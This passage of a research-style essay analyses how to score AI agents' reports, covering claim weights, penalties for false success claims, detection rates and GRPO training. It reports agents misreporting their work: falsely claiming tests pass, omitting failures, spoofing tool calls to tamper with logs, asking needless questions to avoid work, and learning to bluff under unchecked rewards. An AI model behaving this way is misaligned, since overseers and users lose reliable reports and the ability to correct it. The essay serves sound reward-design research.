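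Filtering claims before counting them is one defence against padding. *Core* drops claims that another claim already implies and weights the rest by how surprising they are, given obvious facts such as that the subject of a biography is a person. With this filter, the obvious biographies' scores fell from 83.0% to 36.2% and the repetitive ones' from 78.0% to 21.9%, both below the ordinary biographies' score of 49.6% with the same filter.

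The filter would stop an agent from restating one true detail twenty times. It would probably do little to stop it from listing twenty different details, because each is specific and hard to guess. "I changed 12 lines" is harder to predict than "the tests pass", so a weight based on surprise may well wrongly rank the line count above the test result. *Core* allows other weights, but somebody has to supply them.

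A simpler defence is to fix the number of scored items before reading the report. A grader could treat each of the user's three requests (the bug fix, the migration and the test run) as one item, and mark it correct only if the report addresses it and every claim about it is true. Report A would score one out of three, however many details it adds and however finely it divides the test results. This proposal is untested, and it doesn't cover failures outside the requests, such as a file the agent deleted by accident.

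### Where the weights can come from

The most direct basis for a claim's weight is the reader's loss if the claim is false, meaning how much worse off they are for acting on it than if they had known the truth. For example, a developer who believes that all tests pass may merge a change, when they would have fixed the three failures first had they known about them. An incidental claim causes no loss by definition. A grader never observes this loss, so whoever sets the weights has to estimate it in advance for each kind of claim, even though the same false claim may waste one reader's afternoon and not affect another.

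Ning and colleagues weight each claim by how many reference answers contain it, which avoids the need to estimate losses. They adapt the pyramid method, which researchers first used to evaluate summaries. Three strong models answer the same question, and a program splits their answers into claims and merges those with the same meaning. A claim that appears in all three answers weighs 4, one that appears in two weighs 3, and so on. They assume that a fact included in several good answers must be central.

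To validate the weights, Ning and colleagues had two people rate answers to 50 questions, and the ratings correlated with the weighted score at 0.70 (p = 0.036). A correlation of that size would have about that p-value with nine data points, and the study tested nine models, so the check probably shows how well the score ranks models, not how well it fits individual answers. The check also didn't include an equally weighted score, which might have matched the ratings just as well.

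The pyramid's weights are shallow, too. If outcome claims weighed 4 and incidental claims 2, Report A would still score 20/24, or 0.83.

A worse problem with using the pyramid for agents' reports is that agents often don't mention their failures, and frequency is a good guide to importance only if the reference writers mention what matters. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, only 19.6% of the reports on incomplete reviews disclosed the gap. If three reference reports each had that chance of disclosing a gap, independently, none of them would disclose it about half the time (0.804³ = 0.52). The pyramid would then give a low weight to the statement the reader most needs.

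A grader can also ask a language model directly which claims matter. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of measures called VITAL. A model receives the user's question and the claims in an answer, ranks the claims by how central they are to the question, and labels each as vital, okay or less important. The model is instructed to ignore whether the claims are true. This matters because a wrong answer to the question is still the most important claim. Likewise, a grader should set the weight of "all tests pass" before checking the test log.

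One VITAL measure is the share of vital claims that are supported, which is equivalent to giving the top tier 100% of the score. Another is a flag that is raised if any vital claim is unsupported, the same condition that closes a gate.

Wanner and colleagues tested whether such measures detect an error in the most important fact in an answer. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph in answer to each of 6,733 questions. The model then produced two altered versions of each answer with as few changes as possible, one that removed the most important piece of information and one that falsified it. For example, in an answer about which tribe the Apache leader Geronimo belonged to, it changed the tribe to Sioux and left the rest of the paragraph alone. The table shows the results for questions with a single correct answer.

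| Measure | Normal answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Share of vital reference facts covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

When the answer to the question is wrong, the share of all claims in the top row falls by only 6 points, because each response contains about 22 claims and the error affects little more than one of them. The share of vital claims falls by 24 points, because each response has only four or five. This is good evidence that importance labels make a score more sensitive to the errors that matter.

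The flag is even more sensitive, but it is also triggered by 45% of the normal answers. This isn't a false alarm rate, because some of those answers must contain real errors. But if a training reward were gated on this flag, almost half of the ordinary attempts would earn no reward. The flag was also worse at separating normal from falsified answers on open-ended requests such as "tell me about George Washington", where it was triggered by 52.7% of normal answers and 73.8% of falsified ones. On these requests the model labelled 11 of 29 claims as vital, so many that most answers get at least one wrong. A report on a narrow bug fix is probably more like the single-answer questions in this respect, and a brief on a large code review more like the open-ended ones.

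Labels alone don't determine how large the weights should be. Wanner and colleagues call this an open question and suggest that the answer should follow users' preferences and may vary with the type of question. They tried weights that decline steadily down the ranking, but consider the underlying assumption, that every claim matters more than the one below it, usually false. Such weights also make it easy to shrink the penalty for an error in the top claim by adding more claims. If ten claims have weights from 10 down to 1, an error in the top claim removes 10/55 of the score, or 18%. With thirty claims weighted from 30 down to 1, it removes 30/465, or 6%.

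Removing the key fact hardly changes the top two rows of the table, and it lowers the flag slightly. Only the bottom row changes much, because its denominator is a list of facts that a model extracted from source documents before seeing the answer.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, develop this kind of measure further by giving the facts on the list finer weights. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and from 1 to 5 for salience (how central it is to the topic). The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable coefficients, to get the fact's importance. Then

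importance-weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all facts on the reference list

Suppose the list for the running example contains the bug fix, the three failing tests and the failed migration, each with an importance of 2, and the line count with an importance of 0.25. Report A covers the bug fix and the line count, so its recall is 2.25/6.25, or 0.36. If Report B also states the line count, its recall is 1. Adding details that aren't on the list doesn't change either report's recall.

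Recall can't replace a score for accuracy, because it penalizes a false claim and an omission equally. Report A scores 0.36 whether it claims that all tests pass or leaves the tests out, since the failing tests count as uncovered either way. A grader therefore needs both measures to penalize the false claim more than the omission.

Jafari and colleagues found that models covered a few of the most important facts relatively well but were less reliable at covering the complete list. An unweighted recall score hides this difference. But their method depends on the quality of the sources behind the list, and encyclopedias don't record an agent's failures on a new task.

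### Do graders agree on what is important?

All these schemes need someone to decide which claims should weigh most. If two competent graders sort the claims differently, the weights mostly reflect the choice of grader.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

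Suppose two graders each label half of the claims as outcome claims. By guessing, they would agree on 50% of the claims. If they agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured agreement on a related task, grading how serious it would be for a clinical note to leave out a given fact from the consultation. Without written criteria, two language models agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66.

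Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. The run without a rubric compared two successive models from one family on 171 items, while the run with one compared models from different families on 683. They also compared the grades one family gave with and without the rubric. The kappa was 0.39, so the rubric changed many grades. Overall, it made them more severe.

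Models could also agree because they share a mistake. An independent clinician applied the same rubric to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades. The clinician's grades matched on 9 findings and were one grade away on the other 3. The sample is very small, but the rubric seems to describe something a doctor would recognise.

Fox and colleagues took the lower grade where the two models disagreed, which happened for 93 of 613 facts. A developer could do the same with claims in agents' reports and give the heavy weight only to those that both graders classify as outcome claims. An agent would then be less likely to receive a heavy penalty for a claim of disputed importance. But the penalty for a false claim would also be lighter when its importance is debatable, so training may push the agent towards such claims.

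Claims in agents' reports should be easier to sort than clinical facts, because the task specifies the requested actions. A rubric could use the existing definition of an outcome claim and add any detail the user specifically requested. Nobody appears to have measured how well raters agree when using such a rubric, so a developer should do that before relying on steep weights.

### The case against steep weights

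The objections below follow from the arithmetic of scoring and from the cases already described. No experiment has tested them on agents' reports.

Suppose a report ends with "everything should work now" instead of "all tests pass". A strict grader counts this as a false outcome claim and gives the report 0.64. A lenient grader counts it as a false incidental claim and gives 18/19, or 0.95. A third grader treats it as a prediction with nothing to check and gives a perfect score of 1. With equal weights, the same three readings give 0.90, 0.90 and 1. Under the ten-to-one ratio, a small disagreement about wording can therefore change the score by 0.36, and an agent in training will tend to find the wording that scores best. A developer can close most of the gap with a rule that "should work now" counts as an outcome claim unless the report also states what the agent didn't check. Without that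 exception, the rule would penalize an agent that honestly says it hasn't run the tests but expects the fix to work.

Steep weights also make grading errors on the heaviest claims matter more. Report B has three claims in the outcome tier and eight incidental ones. If the grader wrongly rejects one of the three outcome claims, the score drops by 10/38, or 26 points, compared with 9 points under equal weights. Random errors average out less, too. The effective number of claims in a weighted average is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For Report B this is 38²/308, or about 4.7, so its score is as noisy as if the grader had checked fewer than five equally weighted claims instead of eleven. A gate is even more sensitive to errors: if each verdict on a true outcome claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 14% of reports like B get a zero even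 though all their outcome claims are true.

A good reply to this objection is that the heavy claims are few, so the grader can check them thoroughly, by rerunning the tests or querying the database, and check the rest quickly. Steep weights are much easier to defend when a program can settle the heavy claims than when a language model has to judge them from the log.

The remaining objection is that details sometimes turn out to matter. With a weight of 1 in a report like A, a wrong incidental claim lowers the score by about 3.6 points instead of 10, and a measure that counts only vital claims ignores it. An agent in training then has little reason to get its counts and file names right. Yet users care about some of these details, such as the count of to-do items that was wrong in the case Yang and colleagues describe. The weights for details should therefore be low but above zero, and higher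 when the reader is another agent, which may act on a number or a file name that a human would skip.

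## How large should the penalty for a false success claim be?

Weights determine how much of a report's score depends on its outcome claims. Whether an agent gains from a false claim also depends on the score an honest report would have received. If a report with a false "all tests pass" scores 0.6, and would have scored 0.5 if the agent had admitted the failure, the agent gains from the false claim even when outcome claims are heavily weighted.

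### Four payoffs and a threshold

Suppose an agent has finished its work and must report either success or failure. The work either succeeded or failed, so the reward scheme needs four payoffs:

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Work succeeded** | 1 | u (underclaim) |
| **Work failed** | −L (false success claim) | a (admission) |

The payoff of 1 for a true success claim only sets the scale. Each payoff is the total of the reward for the work and the score for the report.

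Let p be the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that the work succeeded. Reporting success earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and reporting failure earns pu + (1 − p)a. Reporting success therefore pays when

p > (L + a) ÷ (L + a + 1 − u)

The agent loses L + a when it claims success for failed work instead of admitting the failure, and 1 − u when it underclaims. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two losses.

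Suppose an admission earns 0.2 and an underclaim earns 0.5. With no penalty, the agent should claim success whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 0.29. The threshold rises to 0.71 with L = 1, 0.86 with L = 3, and 0.95 with L = 10. Each further increase in the penalty raises the threshold by less.

The payoff for underclaiming, u, matters just as much as the penalty, L. If u rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while L stays at 1, the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.86, about the same effect as tripling L. A developer who rewards hedged reports generously may therefore get far more hedging than they would expect from L alone. But u shouldn't fall below a, or an agent that intends to report failure would score better if its work had failed.

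The right threshold depends on the reader. Suppose acting on a false success claim wastes eight hours of a developer's time, and rechecking work that was fine wastes one. The developer is better off hearing "success" only when the probability of success is above 8/9, or about 0.89. The agent has the same threshold when L + a = 8(1 − u), so with the payoffs above, L should be 3.8.

### Exams and the option to abstain

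Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analysed a similar choice for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of risking a wrong classification. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates Chow's rule. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection, the system should reject whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is at most 1 − c.

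This is the payoff table with L = 0 and u = a = 1 − c. The penalty for rejecting is the same whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. For an agent's report, it makes sense to score these cases separately, because a reader who is told "this may not work" has working code in one case and broken code in the other.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to tests of factual knowledge. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. In the payoff table, this sets a and u to 0. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 when t is 0.9.

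Most tests set the penalty at zero, which makes guessing the best policy at any level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a coding agent's patch scores only if it passes the unit tests, so an agent gains nothing by saying that its patch doesn't work.

The size of the penalty can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and apparently left about half unanswered. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, o4-mini scores −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04.

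A developer can't simply copy the exam penalty into a scheme that also pays for admissions and underclaims. For a threshold of t, the penalty in the full table is

L = (1 − u) × t/(1 − t) − a

With u = 0.5 and a = 0.2, a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 4.3. The exam value of 9 would raise the threshold to 0.95, and more agents would report failure when their work was sound.

Kalai and colleagues consider a penalty based on real harms ideal but impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a confidence threshold in the prompt, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A single model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas developers have to guess how cautious a model should be if the penalty is unstated. The same approach would work for agents. The instructions could say that the user wants to hear "done" only if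 the agent is at least 90% confident. A developer could also vary the number during training, so that the agent learns to follow the instruction instead of one fixed level of caution.

All of this assumes that the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. In the robot tasks of Lyu and colleagues, 73% of Claude Opus 5's success claims were correct. Those claims would have scored an average of 0.46 at L = 1 and −0.08 at L = 3. Reporting failure in those cases instead would have scored 0.42. With the larger penalty, an agent that can't tell its successes from its failures therefore scores best by always reporting failure, and its reports lose their value to the reader.

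### A penalty can pay for checking

Unlike someone sitting an exam, an agent that is unsure whether its code works can usually find out by running the tests. Suppose the agent thinks its code has a 0.8 chance of working, and the tests would show for certain whether it does. If they pass, the agent claims success and earns 1; if they fail, it admits the failure and earns 0.2.

| Penalty L | Claim success untested | Report failure untested | Test, then report | Gain from testing |
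|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 10 | −1.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The last column shows how much testing gains over the better of the two untested reports. The agent should test only if the time or tokens required are worth no more than this gain. The gain is small without a penalty and grows until L reaches 1.8. Beyond that point, an untested success claim is worse than an untested report of failure, and the gain stays at 0.40 however large the penalty gets.

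So a moderate penalty provides most of the benefit in this example. Once L is above that level, a lower payoff for underclaiming, u, would also encourage testing, because the agent would gain less by underclaiming instead. This is a reason not to set u too high.

### When the grader misses false claims

So far every false claim has cost the agent L. Suppose instead that the grader catches a false success claim with probability d, the detection rate, and otherwise treats it as true and pays 1. An agent that knows its work failed can then expect (1 − d) − dL from lying, compared with a from admitting the failure. Lying stops paying only when

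L > (1 − d − a) ÷ d

With a = 0.2, the penalty must exceed 0.6 if the grader catches half of the false claims, and 7 if it catches a tenth. If it catches more than 80%, the agent does better by admitting a known failure even without a penalty.

These values only deter an agent that is certain of its failure. At exactly L = 7 and d = 0.1, any positive chance that the work succeeded is enough to make a success claim worthwhile. To restore the thresholds from before, the penalty has to be much larger:

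| Detection rate | L at which a known lie stops paying | L for a threshold of 0.71 | L for a threshold of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no penalty needed | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 7 | 15 |
| 10% | 7 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 15 | 39 | 79 |

The trade-off between the size and the certainty of punishment comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. For a risk-neutral offender, raising the probability of punishment by a given percentage deters as much as raising its size by the same percentage. An offender who likes risk responds more to the probability, and one who dislikes risk responds more to the size.

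The formula for reports has the same structure. An agent no longer gains from knowingly lying when d × (1 + L) exceeds 1 − a, so halving the detection rate d requires doubling 1 + L. An agent that maximises its average reward is risk-neutral by definition, but a real model may learn less from a very rare penalty than the penalty's average size would suggest.

In Becker's model, catching more offenders costs money for police and courts, so society weighs that cost against the harm from crime. A developer faces a similar choice. Detecting more false claims means paying to rerun tests and inspect long logs, while raising the penalty L only means changing a number. Checking very few reports and punishing the false ones very heavily may therefore seem efficient.

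The main obstacle is false alarms. Let f be the false alarm rate, and suppose that a wrongly flagged report also receives −L. A true success claim then earns 1 − f(1 + L) on average. Unless this is more than u, an agent that knows it succeeded does better by underclaiming. With u = 0.5, a penalty of 7 requires a false alarm rate below 6.25%, and a penalty of 39 requires one below 1.25%. Combining this condition with the one for known lies gives

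f ÷ d < (1 − u) ÷ (1 − a)

With the example payoffs, the right side is 0.625. If a grader flags honest reports at more than 62.5% of the rate at which it flags false ones, no value of L can both deter lies and keep true claims worthwhile. Stigler (1974) similarly argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the difference between the consequences of obeying and breaking the law.

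Stigler also objects to maximum penalties for minor offences. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Similarly, an agent that has begun to exaggerate has no reason to stop if larger exaggerations carry the same penalty. Misstating 37 passing tests as 39 should therefore carry a smaller penalty than claiming that all 40 pass, and inventing a successful migration should carry a larger one than either if the reader would lose more by believing it.

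The detection formula also assumes that a grader who misses a false claim will reward the work. If hidden tests decide the task reward, broken code earns nothing even when the false claim goes undetected, so the agent does better by admitting the failure for even a small reward. The large penalties in the table are therefore needed mostly for work that no test covers, such as file reviews or research briefs, where the grader relies partly on the agent's own account to judge the work.

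### How much to pay for an admission

A larger payment for admissions also makes lying less attractive, which lets the developer use a smaller penalty. The limit comes from effort. Suppose that doing the work costs the agent c and succeeds with probability s, and that the agent reports honestly either way. Working then earns s + (1 − s)a − c on average. Giving up at once and admitting it earns a. The agent works only if

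s × (1 − a) > c

Language models don't get tired, but a reward scheme can penalize them for using tokens or time, and under a fixed budget, effort spent on one part of a task can't go to another. Smyth and colleagues suggest that as tasks become harder or more tedious, completing them takes more effort, while claiming to have completed them still takes little. Admitting failure without having tried takes just as little effort.

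The table shows the trade for a detection rate of 10% and a working cost of 0.1.

| Payment for an admission (a) | L at which a known lie stops paying | Lowest chance of success at which work pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 50% |

At a = 0.8, a penalty of 1 is enough to deter false claims, but the agent abandons any task on which it has less than an even chance of success. Those are the hard tasks a developer most wants it to learn. A modest reward for admitting failure keeps the three options in the right order, with false claims earning the least and honest attempts the most.

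A developer can loosen this limit by rewarding admissions of failure only when they follow a real attempt, which a grader can look for in the trajectory. The developer can also reward them only on tasks known to be impossible, where s is 0, so the reward discourages no useful work. But an agent that can't tell an impossible task from a hard one will respond to the average reward across both, and give up on some of the hard ones.

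Agents often fail to make this distinction. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took existing tool-use tasks and removed the tools used in every successful run they had collected, leaving 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. They asked nine models to judge before starting whether each task was feasible, and to stop if it wasn't. The rate at which models wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B.

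The two models that continued least often, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest of the original, solvable tasks (about 51% and 50%, compared with 56.5% to 59.6% for the others). Caution may have kept them from finishing some tasks. But Cheng and colleagues intended their success measure to be independent of the decision to stop, so the two models may simply be less skilled with these tools. The study didn't vary any reward, so a developer can't use it to determine how large a should be.

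When developers reward agents for admitting failure on impossible tasks, some of those tasks may actually be possible. Human checkers looked at 283 tasks that were meant to be impossible and confirmed that just over 94% were. An agent trained on such a set would sometimes be rewarded for giving up on a task it could have done.

An agent can also give up without admitting it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists unnecessary requests for confirmation among the deceptive behaviours to monitor, and OpenAI had earlier observed them in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Nothing links this habit to rewards for admissions. Still, an agent can avoid work without claiming success by asking a needless question instead of continuing, so a developer who raises a should watch for it.

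### Should an honest mistake cost as much as a contradicted claim?

A false success claim can contradict the agent's own log, as when the log shows three failing tests but the agent reports that all tests pass. It can also be an honest mistake. For example, an agent might report that a bug is fixed because every test passes, when the tests never covered the date format the user cared about.

One argument for penalizing honest mistakes and knowingly false claims equally is that the reader ships broken code either way. The grader also doesn't have to judge what the agent believed. Even with equal penalties, a careful agent loses less than a careless one because it makes fewer false claims. If a careful agent is right 95% of the time when it claims success, a penalty of 3 per false claim averages 0.15 per success claim. An agent that claims success when its own log shows failure receives the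 full penalty of 3 every time the grader catches it.

Equal penalties for unchecked and contradicted success claims also avoid rewarding ignorance. If unchecked claims carried a smaller penalty, an agent could lower its risk by never running the tests, since the log would then contain no results that contradict its claim. This would undo the penalty's incentive to check.

An agent might also alter the evidence. According to Smyth and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Agents that expected the scorer to read their trajectories had been testing ways to tamper with those trajectories. Making the penalty depend more on the log increases what an agent can gain by falsifying it.

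An agent can always avoid contradicting its own record, because the evidence is already in front of it, but it can't always avoid an honest mistake. If it has run every available check and the work still fails 10% of the time, a higher penalty can't make the agent more accurate and can only make it underclaim. With the example payoffs, an agent that is 90% sure should stop claiming success once L exceeds 4.3. Stigler's point about innocent people also applies here, since punishing an agent that did everything right reduces the advantage of doing so.

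The two errors also justify different conclusions about the agent. An honest mistake shows that the tests were incomplete, while a reader who finds that the agent misreported its own log has reason to distrust everything else in the report. OpenAI's definition of deception in the GPT-5 system card makes a similar distinction. It covers responses that misrepresent the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, so it excludes an agent that accurately describes its checks but draws a wrong conclusion.

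Ease of detection gives reasons both for and against a heavier penalty on contradicted claims. A program can often compare a claim about tests with the test log, and by Becker's reasoning an offence that is easy to catch needs a smaller punishment. But such a check should also produce few false alarms, which makes a large penalty safer to use.

A reasonable compromise is to give every false success claim the same base penalty, set by the reader's loss, and add an extra penalty when the agent's log contradicts the claim. The extra penalty should also apply when the agent claims to have verified something but the log contains no relevant check. Otherwise, agents could avoid it by not checking. "All tests pass" would then get the same penalty whether the agent ran no tests or the log showed three failures. "I expect this to work, but I haven't run the tests" would avoid the extra penalty because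 it accurately describes the log. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

### OpenAI's reward for admitting failure

When OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, it gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The GPT-5 system card doesn't give the size of this reward or of any penalty.

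OpenAI built these tasks around situations where its earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the agent didn't have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled tools such as the web browser or made them return error codes. In a third group, it removed something essential from the request, such as the image a question was about.

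Smyth and colleagues suggest why ordinary training may not be enough. If the tasks are easy enough that an agent always does the work it reports, an agent that has learned to report truthfully earns the same reward as one that has learned to claim success every time. Their reports differ only later, when the work takes more effort. Impossible tasks bring out this difference during training, because the truthful agent reports failure while the other still claims success.

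OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. The first three rows give the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive. AbstentionBench contains underspecified or unanswerable questions, and its recall measures how often the model abstained when it should have.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.11 | 0.61 |
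| Questions about a missing image | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| AbstentionBench recall (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.44 |

These are large improvements, and in coding they held for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On OpenAI's own test data, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

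The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, though. The gain is much smaller on AbstentionBench, where the share of missed abstentions fell from 56% to 47%. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding admissions. A version of GPT-5 trained without that reward would have been a better baseline.

GPT-5 did worse than o3 on another test, reported in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, although o3 was more deceptive on average across the evaluations. The system prompt gave the model a goal, and the researchers recorded whether the model reported a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the prompt strongly emphasised the goal, compared with 0% and 1% for o3. Learning to admit that a tool is broken doesn't necessarily teach a model to be truthful when its instructions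 seem to favour a lie.

In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. This figure is far higher than the 17% for coding, but the difference does not show that the training failed or wore off.

The two measurements cover different situations. OpenAI's rates come from tasks with a deliberate obstacle, where an error message or a missing file shows the model that it has failed. The file reviews could be completed, and the only sign of failure was the list of files that the agent hadn't opened. Of all 300 runs by the three GPT-5.6 models, complete or not, 68% produced misleading reports.

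Nearly half of the 93.6% also comes from reports that simply didn't mention the gap. The models explicitly claimed a complete review in only 48.4% of incomplete runs. It's unclear whether a report that only leaves out a failure would count as deception under OpenAI's definition.

The training may still have helped. OverclaimBench didn't test o3, so its results can't show whether GPT-5.6 reports unfinished reviews more or less honestly than models from before the admission reward. They do show that models released after that reward was in use still seldom admit stopping early when nothing forced them to stop.

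## How does reinforcement learning respond to unequal penalties?

The payoffs so far show which report earns the most on average, but training changes a model in small steps, each based on comparing a few sampled attempts rather than on that average. The same payoffs can therefore produce different behaviour, depending on how the training algorithm compares attempts and what else the model is learning at the time.

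### How GRPO turns rewards into pushes

A common algorithm for training agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. This difference is the attempt's advantage. A training step makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a push proportional to its size. GRPO in its original form, which many implementations still use by default, also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

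advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. It succeeds twice and reports success, receiving a reward of 1 each time. It fails three times and admits it, receiving 0.2 each time. The other three times, it fails but claims success, receiving −1 each time. The rewards average −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The table shows the advantages, and how they change if the developer raises the penalty for a false success claim from 1 to 5.

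| | Penalty 1, no division | Penalty 5, no division | Penalty 1, with division | Penalty 5, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success claim | 1.05 | 2.55 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| Admission | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| False success claim | −0.95 | −3.45 | −1.19 | −1.28 |

The larger penalty makes the push against a false claim 3.6 times as strong without division by the standard deviation, but only 8% stronger with it, because the larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. The gap between an admission and a false claim widens from 1.50 to 1.93, but the gap between a real success and an admission shrinks from 1.00 to 0.30. Since the group has three admissions and only two successes, the total push towards admitting failure (1.95) now slightly exceeds the total push towards succeeding (1.90). With an infinite penalty, successes and admissions would both get 0.77, and training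 would no longer favour doing the task over admitting failure.

The model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward. If all eight attempts falsely claim success and earn −5, the average is also −5, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight admit failure. A penalty can therefore discourage false claims only on tasks where the model sometimes gives a different report. If a group contains just two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty. One admission among seven false claims gets an advantage of 2.65, and each false claim gets −0.38, whether the penalty is 1 or 100.

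*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect in models trained to say "I don't know". Its reward follows the exam scheme of Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% when λ is 4.5. But when the model abstains so often that a group contains at most one answer, the answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right. Every penalty then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so training encourages answers to any question that the model would get right more than half of the time. Che and colleagues trained a small answer-or-abstain component on top of a frozen language model with penalties of 1, 4 and 9, and confirmed that the penalty's size had no effect in this situation.

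A larger penalty has some effect when answers are less rare. Che and colleagues calculate the push against answering for a model that answers 5% of the time and is right in 30% of those answers, with groups of 256. Raising the penalty from 1 to 50 makes the push 87 times as strong without division, but only about twice as strong with division.

Division also weakens the large penalties that a developer would need if the grader caught few false claims. Suppose a group has four admissions worth 0.2 and four false claims, each with a 10% chance of being caught. By the earlier formula, a penalty above 7 makes a false claim worth less on average than an admission, and without division the average push turns against the false claims at that point. With division, the average push favours the false claims however large the penalty is. In about two-thirds of such groups, the grader catches none of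 the false claims, and each one gets an advantage of 1. In the remaining groups, division caps the effect of the penalty.

### A reward for claims that nobody checks

Dropping the division doesn't guarantee that a model ends up where the payoffs point. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters with undivided advantages and a reward that pays for an unchecked claim. In their coding task, the model reads a short Python function and its specification, then gives one of two verdicts:

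- "Correct" earns b, whether or not the function has a bug.
- "Buggy" must come with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. It earns r if a program confirms the failure, and 0 otherwise.

Half of the functions contain a bug, and falsely reporting one of these as "correct" is always rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that would have exposed the false reports, but deliberately left them out of the reward so that every buggy function represents one that a developer's tests would miss.

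If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, trying to expose a bug earns p × r on average, while bluffing earns b. Comparing the two payoffs suggests that honesty should survive in training when

p × r ÷ b > 1

Before training, 73.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's counterexamples worked, so with b set to 0.3, r must be above 0.41. The table shows how often this model and Phi-3.5-mini gave the right verdict on functions held out of training. The figures are from step 100, except for Phi's run at 1.25, which lasted 200 steps.

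| Value of pr/b | Qwen: buggy functions called buggy | Qwen: correct functions called correct | Phi: buggy functions called buggy | Phi: correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Both models learned to call almost everything correct only when the ratio was below the threshold, but raising the ratio further did not always improve results. On the test set, which has equal numbers of correct and buggy functions, Qwen's overall accuracy was 73% before training, about 77% after training with a ratio of 2, and 69% with a ratio of 3. Each row reflects a single run per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

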